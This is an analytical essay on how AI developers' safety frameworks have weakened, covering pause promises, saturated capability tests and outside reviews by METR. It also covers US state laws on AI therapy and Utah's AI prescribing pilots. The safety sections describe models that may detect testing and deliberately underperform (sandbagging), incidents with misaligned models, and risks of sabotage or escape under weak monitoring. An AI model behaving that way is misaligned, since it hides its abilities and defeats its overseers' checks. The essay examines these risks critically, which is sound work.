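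In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it does not count as crossing the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that the multiplier stays at 9. Its reason was that the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold in this way.

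OpenAI's revision of its safety framework attracted attention for dropping persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI preferred to address it through its terms of use and by monitoring for violations after release. This is a weaker check because it starts only once people can already use the model.

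The forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main criticism was that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The original framework (OpenAI, 2023) set a clearer rule, allowing release only if safeguards reduced a model's risk score to "medium" or lower.

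### Promises to stop

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as reinforcing what had worked and improving the rest. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

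Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both only for models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when it would lose the most by stopping. A revision in April 2026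 added that the company may also consider pausing in other cases, which it was already free to do.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic is right that one company's pause would not stop the others. But the promise was valuable because outsiders could predict what the company would do when stopping would hurt it, and the flexibility sacrifices that predictability.

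Under OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune reported criticism of the clause. The conditions offer some protection, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them, probably while losing customers to the rival.

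Google DeepMind's framework also makes some protections depend on whether others adopt similar ones. At least part of all three companies' restraint therefore depends on what their competitors do, and a single careless developer could give each of them a reason to relax its own protections.

Companies sometimes slow down without a binding promise to do so. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning after a series of incidents with misaligned models. But a threshold is meant to take effect before such incidents happen.

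### Tests that stop being informative

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to check whether a model has reached it. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how much more the model could do. In June 2026 the evaluator METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without building harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

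Anthropic also finds it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one for automated research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August its best task-based tests in this area no longer showed differences between models.

The threshold still describes the right danger, but the test is outdated and no longer measures how close a model is to the threshold. A company can respond by writing harder tests, which takes longer as the tasks grow from hours to weeks in length, or by asking its staff for their opinion, which is harder for outsiders to check.

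Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that does could behave better than it would in real use. It could also deliberately do badly at a dangerous task to avoid triggering restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) also discusses the problem. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with simulated deployments, monitoring of models during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

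If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have held back or needed a better prompt. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

### The argument from inability

For years, the simplest argument that a model was safe was that it could not do serious harm. If this argument from inability holds, nobody has to show that the model has good intentions or that the safeguards work.

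Suppose a company wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe to be no higher than 1 in 1,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that its model is able to cause one, the company's safeguards can fail one time in ten, since 0.01 × 0.1 is 0.001. If the model is certainly able to cause one, the safeguards can fail only one time in 1,000, so the company would have to make them a hundred times more reliable to keep the risk the same.

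In biology, the companies can no longer argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities, so they rely on classifiers. They still rely mostly on that argument for the risk that models might sabotage their developers or escape control. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

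METR published its review of that part of the report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

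The review is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but its reasoning is worrying for later ones. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the case for thinking the risk is low weakens with each improvement in capability, and the evidence needed to make up for this is not ready. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether the models have only learned in training to do well on them.

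A second review covered automated research. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data for this review, so limited access to information does not alone explain the disagreement.

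Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted.

Some critics, including Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last point is the strongest, since Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions. METR has nonetheless published unwelcome findings more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's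 previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. An outside reviewer with these limits can expose a weak argument but cannot make the company act on the criticism.

### What the law holds in place

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A developer can still change its framework, including by dropping a commitment, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

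In February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law was probably no obstacle, because Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles statutory duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May by publishing a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. Its Preparedness Framework still contains the practices that go further than the law requires. Having two documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the one that regulators enforce.

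The law has more influence over which subjects a framework covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI probably added the tiers because the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists manipulation as a risk they must assess.

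California requires developers to address catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but Calvin also complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a company can address a required topic without restricting itself much.

A legislature that wanted a threshold to hold would have to set it or let someone other than the developer judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic recommends the second option in its policy, under which third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. This would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because competitors would face the same rule. But Calvin complains that a draft bill the company shared with Congress in 2026 would have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block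 a dangerous system and would have overridden significant parts of state law.

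## AI as therapist and as prescriber

Therapists and doctors in the United States need a state licence, which only people can hold. AI now does some of their work, and states have responded in opposite ways. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have passed laws to keep AI out of the therapist's role. Utah is letting AI prescribe medicine and reducing human supervision in stages. Utah's approach is roughly the reverse of the AI companies' approach, because good test results loosen the restrictions, and state officials rather than the developer approve each step.

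### Laws on AI therapy

Tennessee's Senate Bill 1580 is the narrowest of the three laws. Since 1 July 2026, companies that develop or deploy an AI system may not tell the public that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional, according to Healthcare Law Insights (2026). LexBlog (2026) reports that the law is less than a page long and lets private parties sue. Idaho passed a similar law in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

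The Tennessee law restricts what a company says about its chatbot but not what the chatbot does. A company can offer a chatbot that talks to users about their depression every night, as long as it markets the product as something like a wellness companion. The law could also become outdated. If trials showed that a chatbot treated mild anxiety as well as a psychologist does, the company still could not advertise that the chatbot can act as a psychologist, and it might challenge the law for suppressing a true statement.

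Nevada bans similar claims and also some uses of AI in therapy. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits anyone from offering Nevadans an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and records, but not to treat patients directly. A company can face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation.

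The word "specifically" in Nevada's ban probably exempts general assistants, even if they give the same answers as a therapy app, because nobody programmed them specifically for therapy. As general models improve, people have less need for a specialised app, so the ban will cover a shrinking share of the conversations it was meant to stop.

Illinois has the broadest ban. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone from providing or advertising therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan AI writes. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

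An Illinois therapist who approved every AI-written treatment plan without reading it would comply with state law in name only. The law bans therapists from using software to detect despair in a client's voice, even if the software does this better than any human.

The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which could include a general chatbot comforting a user. But it exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as self-help material. If it does, most chatbots could provide what the Act defines as therapy as long as they don't claim to offer it.

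| State | Claims banned | Work banned | What probably escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | That AI is or can act as a mental health professional | None | Any chatbot that its company does not present as a professional |
| Nevada | That AI is a therapist or can provide professional care | Care by AI "specifically programmed" for it | General chatbots whose companies make no such claims |
| Illinois | Offers of therapy by AI alone | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Self-help and general chatbots that do not purport to offer therapy |

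### Emotional support from general chatbots

Many people already use general chatbots for emotional support. In a survey published in JAMA Network Open in November 2025, 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used generative AI for mental health advice. OpenAI's researchers classified about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. People were sending 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 2 percent is about 50 million a day, though many would not count as therapy.

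Neither Illinois nor Nevada appears to have announced a penalty under its law. Even so, the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans. But those users can switch to a general chatbot, which may be worse for them if the app was better at recognising a crisis.

The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV), which campaigned for the state's law, argues in *AI regulation in Nevada* that companies were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. This is a good reason to protect the title "therapist", because people who see a therapist expect someone who is trained and can lose their licence. Illinois also wanted to protect the jobs of human therapists, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025), but that reason is less persuasive to someone who cannot find or afford a therapist.

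Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Only trials can show whether AI therapy is safe and effective. The Vermont General Assembly (2026) exempted studies approved by an ethics or privacy board from its ban on AI mental health services. The Illinois and Nevada bans have no such exemption, so it is harder to collect evidence there that could justify changing them.

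### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah set up its pilots partly to collect evidence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

In the first medical pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, including antidepressants and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the process. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The AI checks a prescription database and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the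 case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Under the original agreement, doctors would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check each renewal after it was sent, and then they would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. But 250 patients spread over nearly 200 medicines is an average of little more than one patient per medicine, so the AI could have begun renewing a blood thinner by itself after a doctor had checked only one such decision, or none.

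The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since corrected this. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It could do this by changing a contract, whereas Illinois would have to amend a statute to adjust its ban.

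In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The state refused the next day, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would follow. The board's role is only advisory, though it now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office.

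Few results are public. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that comparisons of the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians found incidents ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its AI matches doctors' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals, and several of the study's authors share names with people at the company. In the same visits, the AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's only 81 percent of the time, so the agreement rate depends heavily on whether the study compares diagnoses or treatment plans.

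### Nolla's acne prescriptions

A second pilot, which began in October 2026, lets AI write first prescriptions. Adults with acne send facial images and medical information to Nolla Health's app, and the AI chooses from a short list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

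1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives a different account. It says that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10 percent. Before allowing lighter review, the office requires the AI to agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and to never miss a "hard stop", a fact such as pregnancy that rules out treatment by the AI.

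### What the first 100 patients can show

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a serious error rule out only rates above about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

| Cases without a serious error | Rate could still be about | Comparable point in a pilot |
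|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla, end of stage one |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic, end of phase one for one group of medicines |
| 600 | 0.5% | Nolla, end of stage two |

Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error. These figures also hold only if physicians notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the true rate after 100 cases with no error noticed could be as high as about 6 percent. Experiments on human oversight suggest that reviewers are especially likely to miss an AI's errors when they see its answer first.

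A possible 3 percent error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would do little lasting harm, but it would be much too high for blood thinners. The short list of treatments therefore protects Nolla's first patients more than the statistics do.

The test of hard stops is weaker than it looks, because few patients may trigger one. If only five people with severe acne used the app during the test, an AI that misses 45 percent of severe cases would have a 5 percent chance of catching all five. Nolla could test the AI better on many photographs of severe acne before treating anyone.

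Agreement rates also treat all disagreements alike, so choosing a slightly different cream from the physician's counts the same as missing a dangerous condition. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations, just above the required 95 percent. In another renewal pilot, with the company Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Nolla's lower threshold is not necessarily laxer, because doctors can reasonably disagree more about which cream to try first than about whether to renew a prescription.

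Sampling finds common errors but often misses rare ones. If Nolla's AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contained serious errors, a random 10 percent audit would miss all five about 59 percent of the time. Patients and pharmacists would have to report any errors the audit missed.

### Liability and stopping a pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that companies send each AI prescription in Utah under the licence of a physician, who is the "prescriber of record". Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

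The doctor named as prescriber may have done very little. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the state promises not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The state has therefore agreed in writing to accept a doctor who is the prescriber in name only. An injured patient can still seek compensation, but a doctor who does not fear for their licence has less reason to check closely what the AI prescribes.

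Nolla must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to approving every prescription. A pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and the office can end any pilot at any time. These powers are stronger than any state has over the AI companies' safety frameworks.

However, regulators can use them only if they learn of problems, and most of the data comes from the companies. The office says that it audits the main figures and that outside firms examine records from pilots like Nolla's. Doctronic's agreement is weaker. It lists the rates the company will measure but sets no required scores, and it does not require an updated version of the AI to start again in phase one.

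### Doctors' and developers' arguments

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. He said medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". Utah has partly addressed accountability by keeping companies liable. Context is harder to address, because a doctor who knows a patient may notice something the AI never asks about.

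Doctronic replies that many patients do not get that kind of attention now. It told the state in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time could be more careful than current practice. The pilot's benchmarks cannot show this, because they compare the AI with the doctors who review it, not with ordinary renewals.

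The same staged approach would be harder to use for therapy. A bad conversation may do harm weeks later, and the worst outcome, suicide, is rare enough that observing 100 or even 1,000 patients could reveal little about the risk. These are reasons for caution about AI therapists, but the bans in Illinois and Nevada do not make general chatbots more cautious. Both states can reserve the title of therapist for humans indefinitely while people take more of their problems to AI, and nobody has to report how those conversations go. Utah lets AI do some of the prescribing that was reserved for doctors, but it receives monthly reports in return.

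### Federal law and the prescriber bill

A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether only licensed humans can prescribe acne treatments. Utah says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that does not answer either question. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, examines the FDA's role in the Doctronic pilot.

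Utah officials are considering more permanent arrangements. Slides from the State of Utah include a model based on physician licensing, in which an AI would go through FDA-evaluated training and a "digital residency" monitored by the state. In the slides, the state also asks for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would settle Gerke's question about who can prescribe. It would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The bill went to a House committee and does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027.
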